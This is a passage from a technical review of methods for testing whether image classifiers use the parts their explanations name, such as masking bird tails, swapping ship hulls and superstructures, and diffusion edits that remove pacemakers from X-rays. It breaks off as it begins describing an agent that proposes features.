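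The original result for ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of a picture with stored patches from training, is wrong. Its correctness score was given as 0.24, equivalent to a correlation of −0.52. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reports an error in the published code. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75, a correlation of 0.50.

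### Models that output a score for the tail

A concept bottleneck model predicts a species in two steps. A network g turns the picture x into scores between 0 and 1 for named properties, such as "white tail". A simpler network f then predicts the species from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong. But the "white tail" score helps explain why the model predicted a species only if the score depends on the tail, which can be tested by removing the tail from the picture.

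Most of these models learn from CUB, the bird dataset used in the eye-tracking study. For each photograph, one crowd worker judged 312 properties and rated each judgement from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The dataset also marks the positions of 15 body parts. Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, reduced the list to 112 properties and replaced the individual judgements with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. If most photographs of a species show a white tail, all of them are labelled "white tail", even those where a branch hides the tail.

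*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels agree with the workers' judgements in about 82% of cases. Counting only the judgements that workers called definite raised this to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen a property that the vote removed, for instance because only one sex of the species has it. Hidden parts account for a minority of the disagreements.

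Concept bottleneck models nevertheless match the species labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that judged only what each photograph shows would match them about 82% of the time, so the extra agreement must come from recognising the species. The argument is plausible, but 82% is probably too low a limit because workers made mistakes. For example, one worker recorded properties of the body and tail for a photograph that shows only the head.

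The team also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' judgements alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model that received the photograph. The judgements are noisy, and yes-or-no answers lose detail, such as the exact shade of a feather, so the team treats 37.5% as a reference point rather than a ceiling. Still, the gap is large, and some of it may come from information in the photograph other than the named properties.

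### Masking the tail of a real bird

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, hid body parts in CUB photographs and measured the change in each concept score. Let g_j(x) be the score for property j, and let x_j be the picture with the body part for that property blacked out. Their two measures are

relevant masking = average of |g_j(x_j) − g_j(x)|

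irrelevant masking = average of |g_j(x_k) − g_j(x)|

where k is a property of a different body part whose region does not overlap the first. If "white tail" depends on the tail, blacking out the tail should change the score a lot and blacking out the head should change it little. The team tested four kinds of model:

| Model | Matching part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
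| Label-free (a language model proposes the concepts) | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic (a vector with an uncertainty) | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Hiding the correct part had almost exactly the same effect as hiding an unrelated one. The numbers are small partly because most of the 112 properties are probably absent from any one bird, and a score near zero has little room to fall. That affects both columns, so it doesn't explain their similarity. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls, the same measures were 0.144 and 0.095 for the standard model, so the test can detect a difference when there is one.

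In an appendix, Raman and colleagues looked at tail colour and tail shape separately. A small mask might leave enough of the tail visible to preserve the score, so they covered a circle around the tail's centre and increased its radius from 1% to 30% of the picture's width. They examined only predictions with at least 75% confidence, and expected that confidence to fall towards 50% as the tail disappeared. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the large ones changed the confident predictions little. At 30%, a mask entirely inside a square picture covers 28% of its area, so it would hide the tail and often a good part of the bird.

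Masking artefacts are unlikely to explain this result. A black patch usually disturbs the scores, as it did for the ResNet-50, but here they hardly moved. In a separate check with all the body parts, the team replaced black with the average pixel value and saw the same pattern.

They suggest that the models infer tail colour from other parts, such as the chest. They also prove that a concept predictor can be accurate in this way. Suppose that a model knows s other properties of the bird, each a clue to tail colour. Each clue appears in at least a share β of pictures, and when it appears, it gives the wrong colour at most a share α of the time. A predictor that uses only these clues can then achieve

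error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue appears, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each present in 30% of pictures and wrong 2% of the time, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. A "tail colour" score could therefore be about 95% accurate without using any tail pixels.

Raman and colleagues recommend smaller models and more varied training pictures, so that properties occur in more combinations. They also recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models, but the results on birds do not support this, because those models' scores change less whether the part that disappears is the correct one or an unrelated one.

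### Tail scores that come from the head

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the scores by limiting how much of the picture could influence them. They used BagNets, which process small patches separately, and trained them to predict the 112 properties from the species labels. They then froze the concept scores and trained a simple linear classifier to name the species from them.

| Network | Area behind each feature | Accuracy of concept scores | Species accuracy from those scores |
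|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting features to patches of 33 × 33 pixels cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy that the workers' judgements allow. Much of the species information in the ResNet50's scores therefore seems to come from areas larger than these patches. Some of the drop may have other causes, because a BagNet differs from a ResNet50 in more than patch size, and very small patches miss shapes and patterns that are legitimately part of a property.

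The training objective also affects the concept scores. When the team trained BagNet-33 to predict the species and the properties together, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept score accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The scores carried more information about the species and less about the properties they are named after.

BagNet-33 also made it possible to find the exact source of each score. The network compares every patch with a learned vector for the property and keeps only the highest similarity:

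score for property j = highest similarity between any patch and vector j

The winning patch alone therefore determines the score. For properties that the network correctly found, the team measured how often the centre of this patch lay within about 34 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide, of the marked body part. They counted only photographs in which the part was visible, and compared training on species labels with training on the workers' judgements.

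| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on individual judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

After training on species labels, the network mostly predicted properties of the body, wings and tail from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so any patch that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its tail, and on most birds the head is the most recognisable part. Training on individual judgements weakened this shortcut but did not solve the problem for tails. The 8% in the table is roughly what randomly chosen patches would score, because a circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture. The measure is strict for tails, because a patch near one end of a long tail may be more than 34 pixels from the marked point. That could explain some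 of the misses, but it is unlikely to explain a rate as low as 1%.

These locations show that many of the BagNet's scores measured something about the head. The model's 43% species accuracy is therefore not evidence that its scores contain only the named properties, even though it is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support.

In a final test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each score is supposed to describe. They compared BagNet-33 with a concept embedding model, both trained on species labels. The last two columns below are derived from the differences they report.

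| Model | Drop: matching part blurred | Drop: random region blurred | Drop: unrelated part blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| Concept embedding (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

The scales differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. For the BagNet, blurring an unrelated part had about two thirds of the effect of blurring the matching one. With only the random region as a comparison, its scores would look well connected to the correct parts. The breakdown by part suggests why unrelated parts had so much effect. Blurring the head caused a drop of 0.755 for head properties, while blurring the corresponding parts for all other properties caused a drop of only 0.135. The team gives no separate figure for the tail.

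The concept embedding model's scores barely changed whatever the team blurred, which agrees with the results of Raman and colleagues for the same type of model. Yet blurring the matching part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This is possible because the model predicts the species from the vectors behind the scores, and these contain additional information. A linear classifier named 69.7% of the birds correctly from the scores and 75.0% from the vectors, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. Someone who read only the scores would not learn why the prediction had changed. (The audit also reports changed predictions for BagNet-33, but these are hard to interpret because the team never trained that network's own species layer.)

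### Is it wrong to infer a hidden tail?

A birdwatcher who recognises a barn swallow from its head will say that it has a forked tail, even if a roof hides the tail. A classifier that makes the same inference may not deserve criticism. The inference is often accurate, and a model needs it to match some CUB labels, which describe parts that the photograph does not show. Saralajew and colleagues accept that extra information in concept scores can be harmless. They cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need this extra information to be accurate.

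An inferred tail still fails as an explanation of how the model identified the species. If the model recognises a swallow by its head, derives "forked tail" from that, and then cites the forked tail as a reason for answering "swallow", the tail has contributed nothing. Correcting the score may not help either. Suppose that a person sees a notched tail in the photograph and lowers the score for "forked tail". The second part of the model learned to treat that score as evidence about the whole bird, so the correction can have an effect that has little to do with tails. (Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but did not test such corrections.)

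The inference also fails on exceptions, which are often the reason for checking the part. For example, early MD-80s vary in tail cone shape, so a model that recognised the variant and reported its most common cone would be wrong about many of these aircraft, even in photographs that show the cone clearly.

The objection does reveal a weakness in masking tests. A model could use the tail when it is visible and infer it from the species when it is not. Hiding the tail would make this model switch to inference, so its score might stay the same, like that of a model that never uses the tail. The masking results of Raman and colleagues cannot distinguish these two models. The locations measured with BagNet-33 are better evidence, because the tail was visible in those photographs and the scores still came from elsewhere. For other networks, replacing the tail with one of a different shape is more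 informative than hiding it, because the visible tail then differs from the one the model would infer.

### Shuffling the descriptions

The same idea applies to classifiers that compare a picture with written descriptions. CLIP, trained on pairs of images and texts, can classify a bird by finding the text that best matches the photograph. Menon and Vondrick added descriptions of each species' appearance to the species names, and accuracy improved on many tasks. In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how much the descriptions contribute by replacing each one with a description from another species while keeping the names correct. Accuracy on CUB fell only from 53.78% to 52.88%.

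Most of the accuracy came from the species names. When the team removed them and kept the correct descriptions, accuracy was 5.89%, and shuffling the descriptions reduced it to 0.59%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. The descriptions thus contained a little useful information, but it was redundant when the names were present. Replacing common names with scientific ones, which are rarer in CLIP's training data, also cut accuracy, to 7.66%.

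Pham and colleagues' classifier, PEEB, uses no species names. To score a species, it locates 12 body parts, compares each with GPT-4's description of that part, and adds the 12 similarities. Shuffling the descriptions cut its accuracy from 64.33% to 0.88%, so its answers depend on the text.

This does not show that the tail description depends on the tail in the photograph. PEEB had trained on other pictures of the same species with the same descriptions, so a description could partly serve as a name for the species. Its image network is also a vision transformer, so the features it computes for the tail region can include information from the head. A more specific test would shuffle only the tail descriptions, then check whether the original descriptions still match equally well when the photograph shows a different tail.

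## Swapping a part between two real objects

Replacing a part with a different one is a better test than hiding it, because a network can infer a hidden part from the rest of the object. An early method, in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), searched photographs of two bird species for the fewest exchanges that would change a network's answer from the first species to the second. It exchanged activations instead of pixels, using a late layer of the network that describes the picture as a coarse grid of cells. The program tried every pair of cells, kept the exchange that most increased the probability of the second species, and repeated this until the answer changed. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, it picked the beak. But the two cells did not have to show the same part, so the program could replace a wing with a head. *Making Heads or Tails*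 (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by favouring pairs of cells that, according to a second network, showed the same part.

This kind of search finds an exchange that is enough to change one answer, but it doesn't measure how much a network relies on a part the researcher chose in advance. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, preprint, October 2026) fixed the parts beforehand and tried every combination of them to study classifiers that name a ship's type. Many types have similar hulls, and according to the paper, the superstructure (everything above the deck) mostly defines the type. For example, a bulk carrier has deck cranes and a container ship has stacks of containers.

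### Sixty-four versions of one ship

The test starts with a photograph of a ship, the recipient, and borrows parts from a second ship, the donor:

1. Find the recipient's outline with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object. Split the outline into hull and superstructure with another version of this network, trained on 1,014 ships on which a person had marked the deck line.
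2. Find the ship's long axis using principal component analysis of the positions of its pixels, and divide its length into three equal parts. This gives six cells, three of hull and three of superstructure.
3. Rotate, shift and scale the donor so that the two ships line up.
4. To replace a cell, stretch the donor's matching cell to a similar size and paste it inside the boundary of the recipient's cell. Fill any gap from the surrounding pixels, and leave the other cells and the background unchanged.
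5. Make all 2⁶ = 64 combinations, including the original, and record whether the classifier still names the recipient's type.
6. Repeat this with four donors of other types and two of the recipient's own type, which takes 64 × 6 = 384 runs of the classifier per ship.

Trying every combination of swaps helps when cues are redundant, because swapping one part may change the classifier's answer only if another part is swapped too, as in the toy aircraft classifier.

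### Influence, hull-share and the same-class control

Let F(d, z) be 1 if the classifier names the recipient's type when the set of cells z comes from donor d, and 0 if it does not. The influence of cell p is then

influence of p = average over d and z of |F(d, z) − F(d, z with p switched)|

In words, it is the share of comparisons in which switching that one cell changes whether the classifier is right. The hull-share is

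hull-share = total influence of the hull cells ÷ total influence of all cells

This invented example shows the calculation for an object with only two parts, a hull and a superstructure. The recipient is a container ship, and the table records whether the classifier still labels it "container ship".

| Donor | Nothing swapped | Hull swapped | Superstructure swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
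| A (other type) | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| B (other type) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| C (other type) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D (other type) | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| E (same type) | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| F (same type) | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Each donor gives two comparisons for the hull, one with the recipient's superstructure and one with the donor's, so donors A to D give eight. Switching the hull changes the result in three of the eight (one for A and two for D), so its influence is 0.375. Switching the superstructure changes the result in five of its eight comparisons, so its influence is 0.625. The hull-share is 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.625), or 37.5%.

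Some of these errors may come from the editing. Donors E and F provide the same-class control, in which every part of the picture belongs to a container ship. Any error must then come from visible seams, filled gaps or ordinary differences between container ships. Mohammad and Younis subtract this effect:

corrected influence = influence with other-type donors − influence with same-type donors

With E and F, switching the hull changes the result in one of four comparisons, and so does switching the superstructure. Subtracting this rate of 0.25 gives corrected influences of 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 for the hull and 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375 for the superstructure. The hull's corrected share is 25%.

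Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) had used a similar control for backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Accuracy was therefore 6.0 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones. Without the same-class pictures as a control, the background's effect would have seemed to be 19.9 points.

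The full set of combinations also shows whether parts act separately. In the example, the share of other-type donors for which the classifier stays right is 1 with nothing swapped, 0.5 with the hull swapped, 0.25 with the superstructure swapped and 0 with both. Swapping the hull lowers this share by 0.375 on average, and swapping the superstructure lowers it by 0.625. The interaction, which would be zero if the two losses simply added up, is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The variance of the four shares splits exactly into three terms:

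(0.375 ÷ 2)² + (0.625 ÷ 2)² + (0.25 ÷ 4)² = 0.035 + 0.098 + 0.004 = 0.137

The separate effects of the two parts account for 97% of this variance. For the real ships, single cells accounted for 63%, pairs for another 17% and larger combinations for the remaining 20%. The influence of single cells therefore leaves more than a third of the variance for the ships unexplained.

### A check with planted hulls

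Nobody knows how much a classifier of real ships should respond to the hull, so Mohammad and Younis first tested their swaps on a planted shortcut. They divided ships into two classes that differed in superstructure and gave each ship one of two donor hulls. The hull matched the class in 90% of the training pictures but did not predict it in the test pictures. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of three pairs of donor hulls, five training methods and three random starts.

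They compared two measurements. One was the flip rate, the share of correctly classified pictures whose predicted class changed when the other planted hull replaced the first. The other was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group when test pictures are grouped by class and by the suspect cue. Waterbirds has four groups, because each of its two kinds of bird appears on land and on water. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training was right on 97.3% of Waterbirds pictures overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. *BiasFlow* (2026) still describes worst-group accuracy as the standard benchmark for methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts.

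| Training method | Needs group labels? | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 19.7% | 56.3% |
| JTT (retrain with extra weight on early mistakes) | No | 25.0% | 52.9% |
| Subsampling to equal group sizes | Yes | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| GroupDRO (minimise the worst group's loss) | Yes | 47.1% | 26.9% |
| DFR (retrain the last layer on balanced groups) | Yes | 65.3% | 12.3% |

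Across the 45 networks, those with a higher flip rate tended to have lower worst-group accuracy (correlation −0.94). This strong correlation is partly expected, because the two measurements count many of the same errors. When a ship's hull agrees with its class, exchanging the planted hulls turns the image into one from a conflict group. If the network's answer then flips, it has made the kind of error that lowers worst-group accuracy.

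Another check used a hull from a class the network had not seen in training. For one of the three pairs of hulls, swapping in this third hull changed 23% of answers after ordinary training and 12% after DFR. The effect is much smaller than with the planted hulls (79% and 8% for the same pair), but it is better evidence that the test measures reliance on hulls in general. Neither check used the corrected hull-share, the main statistic for real ships.

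Measuring reliance on the cue directly is still useful, because worst-group accuracy requires a label for the suspect cue in every test picture and can rise for reasons other than reduced reliance, for instance if a network memorises more of the exceptions. Models with similar accuracy can differ in their reliance on a cue outside vision too. In one experiment in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), models whose accuracy differed by about two percentage points differed by 16.7 points in their reliance on a misleading field.

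Heat maps could not replace the swaps. In a version of the test with coloured hulls, the Grad-CAM heat map correctly marked the hull as important but barely showed how much less it mattered after retraining with DFR. Retraining reduced the flip rate from 39% to 12%, while the share of the heat map on the hull fell only from 34% to 31%.

### Results on real ships

The main experiment used MARVEL, a collection of ship photographs, and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. The network chose the correct ship type from 26 options in 77.6% of test pictures. The table gives average influences over 277 ships.

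| Cell | Other-type donors | Same-type donors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, first third | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, last third | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, first third | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| Superstructure, last third | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The average influence of a cell was 0.18 before the correction and 0.06 after it. About two thirds of the apparent importance of a part thus came from the editing and from differences between ships of the same type. The corrected hull-share was 46%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 52%. The correction barely changed this figure, because it reduced the influence of hull and superstructure by similar proportions. (The uncorrected influences in the table give 45%.)

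The hull-share may be as high as 46%, even though the hull supposedly doesn't define the type, because the hull is about half of the ship and the classifier used the whole ship fairly evenly. In a separate set of 194 ships with hand-marked deck lines, the segmentation network assigned 52% of the ships' pixels to the hull, and the hull-share was 49%, so the hull was slightly less influential per pixel than the superstructure.

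Errors in locating the deck line probably matter little. On the same 194 ships, replacing the network's boundaries with the hand-marked ones changed the hull-share by about one percentage point. The hull-share was broadly similar for other classifiers, at 46% for a ResNet-50 and 39% for a vision transformer. On SeaShips, a second dataset with only six types, the hull-share was 31%, but that figure comes from just 48 ships.

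Replacing a single cell changed the predicted type for 44% of the MARVEL ships. This figure counts a ship if replacing any of its six cells with one from any of four donors changed the prediction, so each ship had 24 chances to fail. On a common set of ships, the share rose from 45% with four donors to 52% with eight. The count also has no same-class correction, so seams may have caused some of the changes. It suggests that many predictions were fragile, but it doesn't measure the share of ships whose predicted type depended on one part.

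### A part can matter without deciding the class

Influence measures whether a swap makes the classifier wrong, but not which wrong answer it gives. Suppose a container ship receives a tanker's hull and the classifier no longer answers "container ship". If it answers "tanker", the hull determined the class. If it answers "bulk carrier", the new hull weakened the evidence for "container ship" but did not provide enough evidence for "tanker".

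Mohammad and Younis separated these outcomes by replacing each ship's entire hull with one from another type and leaving the rest unchanged. Across 476 such swaps, the classifier predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the donor hull's type 4.8% of the time, and a third type in the remaining 22%. The hull accounted for nearly half of the sensitivity but rarely determined the predicted type when it conflicted with the superstructure.

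The comparison was somewhat uneven because the recipient's outline and background also stayed in the picture and could support the original type. In a separate set of 400 pairs, the classifier kept its original answer 66% of the time when only the superstructure was original and 39% when only the hull was. The superstructure was thus the stronger cue in both experiments, but the hull contributed more than the 4.8% figure suggests.

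Swapping facial features shows the same distinction more sharply. In *What makes you, you?*, Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) used a 3D face model to move the eyes, nose or mouth from one photograph to another. When both photographs showed the same person, recognition fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so the editing itself had little effect. When the eyes and eyebrows came from someone else, the network recognised the original person 32.9% of the time, down from 96.2%, but identified the donor only 1.1% of the time. With another person's nose or mouth, it still recognised the original person more than 91% of the time.

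How often a network identifies the altered face as the donor also depends on the task. The network had 2,622 people to choose from. When Ferrari and colleagues instead had three other networks find the closest match among 50 people, swapping the eyes led the networks to pick the donor in 12% to 27% of cases.

### Training remedies that did not lower the hull-share

Mohammad and Younis then asked whether training methods meant to reduce shortcuts would lower the hull-share on real ships. They could test only methods that work without group labels, because nobody had labelled the ships by whether the hull was misleading. Besides JTT, these were:

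- LfF trains one network to exploit easy cues, and gives a second network more weight on the pictures that the first finds hard.
- AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on pictures that the original network classified with low confidence.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.
- Hull randomisation replaces the hull with a donor's in about half of the training pictures and keeps the label.
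- Background swapping does the same with the background.

| Training method | Hull-share | Paired change in percentage points | Ships that change type after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.4% | – | 51.3% |
| CutMix | 39.6% | +0.2 | 42.0% |
| Hull randomisation | 40.8% | +1.2 | 54.8% |
| JTT | 39.9% | +0.2 | 50.5% |
| LfF | 41.7% | +2.2 | 53.8% |
| AFR | 39.9% | +0.6 | 47.8% |
| Background swapping | 46.1% | +6.9 | 73.3% |

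The paired changes compare each method with ordinary training, using only ships that both classifiers got right. None of the methods lowered the hull-share. The only clear change was an increase after background swapping, perhaps because a network that can't use the background has to use more of the ship. CutMix made the classifier less sensitive to a single swap without changing the balance between hull and superstructure.

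The experiment used about 70 ships per method and three random starts. It could reliably detect changes of about four percentage points, so it can't rule out smaller reductions. The result held in a second analysis that measured changes in probability on the same 104 ships for every method, including ships that some of the networks misclassified.

Hull randomisation may have failed because half of the training ships kept their own hulls, so the hull still predicted the type fairly well. When Xiao and colleagues gave every training picture a random background, the network was almost equally accurate with same-class and random backgrounds. Randomising every hull would be a stronger test, and would show whether the corrected hull-share falls when the hull does not predict the type in the training data. None of the experiments on real ships established this.

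Mohammad and Younis conclude that group labels make the difference, because DFR succeeded on the planted hulls while its label-free counterpart, AFR, failed on real ships. However, these experiments differed in network, data and measurement as well as in group labels. On the planted hulls, subsampling used group labels and still did little better than JTT, which did not. Group labels may be necessary for removing this kind of shortcut, but they were not sufficient. (Retraining only the last layer, as DFR does, raises a separate question about what the earlier layers still encode.)

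### Roofs, grilles and wheels

The method also worked on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, after Mohammad and Younis redefined the parts. An existing detector located parts from a list of words such as "wheel" and "headlight", so nobody had to mark boundaries by hand. Five parts give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The classifier was 92.4% accurate, and the influences below are averages over 80 correctly classified cars.

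| Part | Other-model donors | Same-model donors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof and windows | 0.680 | 0.205 | 0.476 |
| Side | 0.210 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| Front | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.045 |
| Wheels | 0.034 | 0.056 | −0.022 |
| Rest of the body | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The roof and windows had about ten times the influence of the front, which includes the grille and headlights. The wheels' small raw influence disappears after the correction, which shows why the control matters. The zeros for the rest of the body are suspicious. Even same-model swaps of wheels changed some answers, so swaps of a painted region would probably change at least a few. Counting the changed pixels would show whether the classifier ignored that region completely or the swap barely altered it.

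Mohammad and Younis planted shortcuts on cars, but tested them by changing colours rather than swapping parts. The result for the roof and windows therefore depends on swaps working as well on cars as they did on ships.

### Limits of the swaps

The swap keeps the recipient's outline, which is its most serious limit for testing diagnostic features. The program takes the colours, texture and fittings of the donor's superstructure but fits them inside the recipient's profile. If a classifier recognises a bulk carrier by the profile of its cranes against the sky, that evidence stays in the picture after the swap. The shape of the hull also stays, so the hull-share could be too high or too low. Tail cones differ mainly in outline, so an aircraft version of the test would have to let the outline change.

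The pictures also look edited. Subtracting the same-class control removes the effect of the editing only if swaps within a type and between types leave traces that disturb the classifier equally. This is uncertain, partly because the team picked other-type donors with proportions similar to the recipient's but drew same-type donors at random. When they also picked other-type donors at random as a check, the corrected hull-share was 52%, compared with 51% for matched donors. But the uncorrected share barely changed either, and the interval for the random donors ran from 40% to 66%, so the check only weakly supports the assumption. Mohammad and Younis themselves trust the direction of a comparison but not a gap of three to five percentage points.

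As an independent check, an image generator could repaint the part inside a fixed boundary, which would leave different traces from pasting. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) developed such a method in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. However, the classifier guides the repainting towards a different answer, so the method, like the early searches, looks for a change that alters the classifier's answer and doesn't sample typical parts of another class.

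Swapping also requires objects whose parts correspond. Ships and cars are rigid and easy to line up when seen from the side. The team excluded ships photographed from angles that made them look nearly square. A bird can turn its head, spread its wings or hide its tail, so a program would first have to work out which pixels correspond. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so a complete test is practical only up to about eight parts.

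Even a precise hull-share would not show that the classifier has a fault, because the hull, though a coarse cue, may be good evidence for some types of ship. Mohammad and Younis leave open whether relying on it is a shortcut in natural photographs. Testing this would require photographs of ships whose hulls don't match their type, such as ships converted from one type to another, to compare the classifier's errors on them with its errors on ordinary ships.

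## Generated image pairs that differ in one feature

The aim is to make a matched pair, two images that differ in one chosen feature and as little else as possible. Cut-and-paste swaps leave seams, and the new part has to fit inside the old outline. An image generator can instead redraw the part so that its shape changes and the surrounding pixels still match.

Many recent generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures a little at a time and can therefore turn pure noise into a new picture. To edit a photograph, a program adds enough noise to hide the details but not the layout, then removes it again while steering the result. Researchers steer it in two ways:

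- In a named edit, the tester chooses the feature. The generator adds or removes it regardless of how the classifier responds, and the tester measures how much the classifier's output changes. This shows how much the classifier relies on that feature.
- In a guided search, the classifier's own output steers the generator towards the smallest realistic change that alters the answer. A person then looks at what changed. This shows what could change the answer, and it may reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

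The flip rate measures a model's reliance on a feature only when that feature was chosen for editing in advance. A guided search, such as the early searches for part exchanges, stops once the model's answer flips, so it doesn't show whether the model also relies on the features left unchanged.

### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Pacemakers are a common treatment for heart disease, so a network trained to detect enlarged hearts may learn to detect pacemakers. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, measured this kind of reliance with named edits. Their program, FastDiME, works as follows:

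1. Train a helper network to recognise pacemakers. It is separate from the classifier under test.
2. Add noise to an X-ray.
3. At each step of removing the noise, estimate the finished picture. Adjust the current picture so that the helper becomes less confident that the estimate shows a pacemaker, with a penalty for differences from the original.
4. From halfway through, when the estimates are no longer blurred, use a mask. Set it to 1 where the estimate clearly differs from the original and to 0 everywhere else, then combine the two pictures:

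picture = mask × edited picture + (1 − mask) × original picture

The program recomputes the mask at every step, so nobody has to draw it. An earlier method restored the unchanged areas in a separate final stage without a helper, so the removed feature could in principle come back. FastDiME keeps using the helper to steer the image after each reset.

To check that the edits measure reliance on the suspected shortcut, the team trained classifiers on data built so that the shortcut appeared in 50% (no correlation), 75% or 100% of the pictures with the label. They then removed the shortcut from test pictures that had it and added it to those that did not. The table shows the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence.

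| Label | Shortcut | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The change grew with the correlation in every row. The 50% column is a control because the shortcut did not help those classifiers predict the label. Their outputs still changed by up to 0.14, so about a third of the 0.36 change for pacemakers may come from the editing.

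The direction of the changes helps separate reliance on a feature from side effects of the editing. With a 100% correlation, removing a pacemaker lowered the confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. With no correlation, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so the individual changes went both ways and cancelled out. The results for smiles are less clear. With no correlation, removing a smile and adding one moved the age score in the same direction on average (by 0.09 and 0.04, respectively). Reliance on smiles would move the score in opposite directions, so this is probably a side effect.

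Ordinary testing can also reveal a shortcut, but only if it includes balanced pictures. The pacemaker classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on pictures with the same 100% correlation and 0.58 on balanced pictures. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that the classifier ranks every diseased patient above every healthy one. Unlike the edits, this comparison requires a diagnosis for every balanced picture. Weng and colleagues also point out that it can't identify the cue. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have printed text markers, either one could cause the gap. Removing only the pacemaker tests whether the classifier relies on it.

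### Changing the view of an X-ray

A mask helps little when a feature affects the whole image. For example, patients who are too ill to stand often have their chest X-rayed from front to back instead of back to front, which changes how the whole image looks. These patients are also more likely to have an effusion (fluid around the lungs), so a classifier could use the view as a shortcut to predict effusion.

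Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that takes the attributes view, sex, age and effusion as input. To change an X-ray's view, they first run the generator backwards, from the X-ray and its true attributes to a noise code. The code should capture everything that the attributes do not determine, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. They then change the view attribute and run the generator forwards from the same code.

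They trained ten effusion classifiers, each with a stronger planted correlation between view and effusion than the last. As the correlation grew, the share of predictions that changed when the generator flipped the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten and did not show this difference. An unbiased test set could have shown it, but hospitals do not always have one.

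The generator may have changed the fluid as well as the view. A separate classifier gave the original effusion status for only 72.6% of pictures after a change of view, compared with 82.7% after a change of age and 80.7% after a change of sex. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been correct responses to changed fluid. This could account for much of the 11% rate in the unbiased classifier, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate was four times as high in the most biased one.

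### An agent that proposes the feature

Named edits require the tester to suspect a feature first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated this step with an agent, a language model that runs experiments by writing code. It works in a loop:

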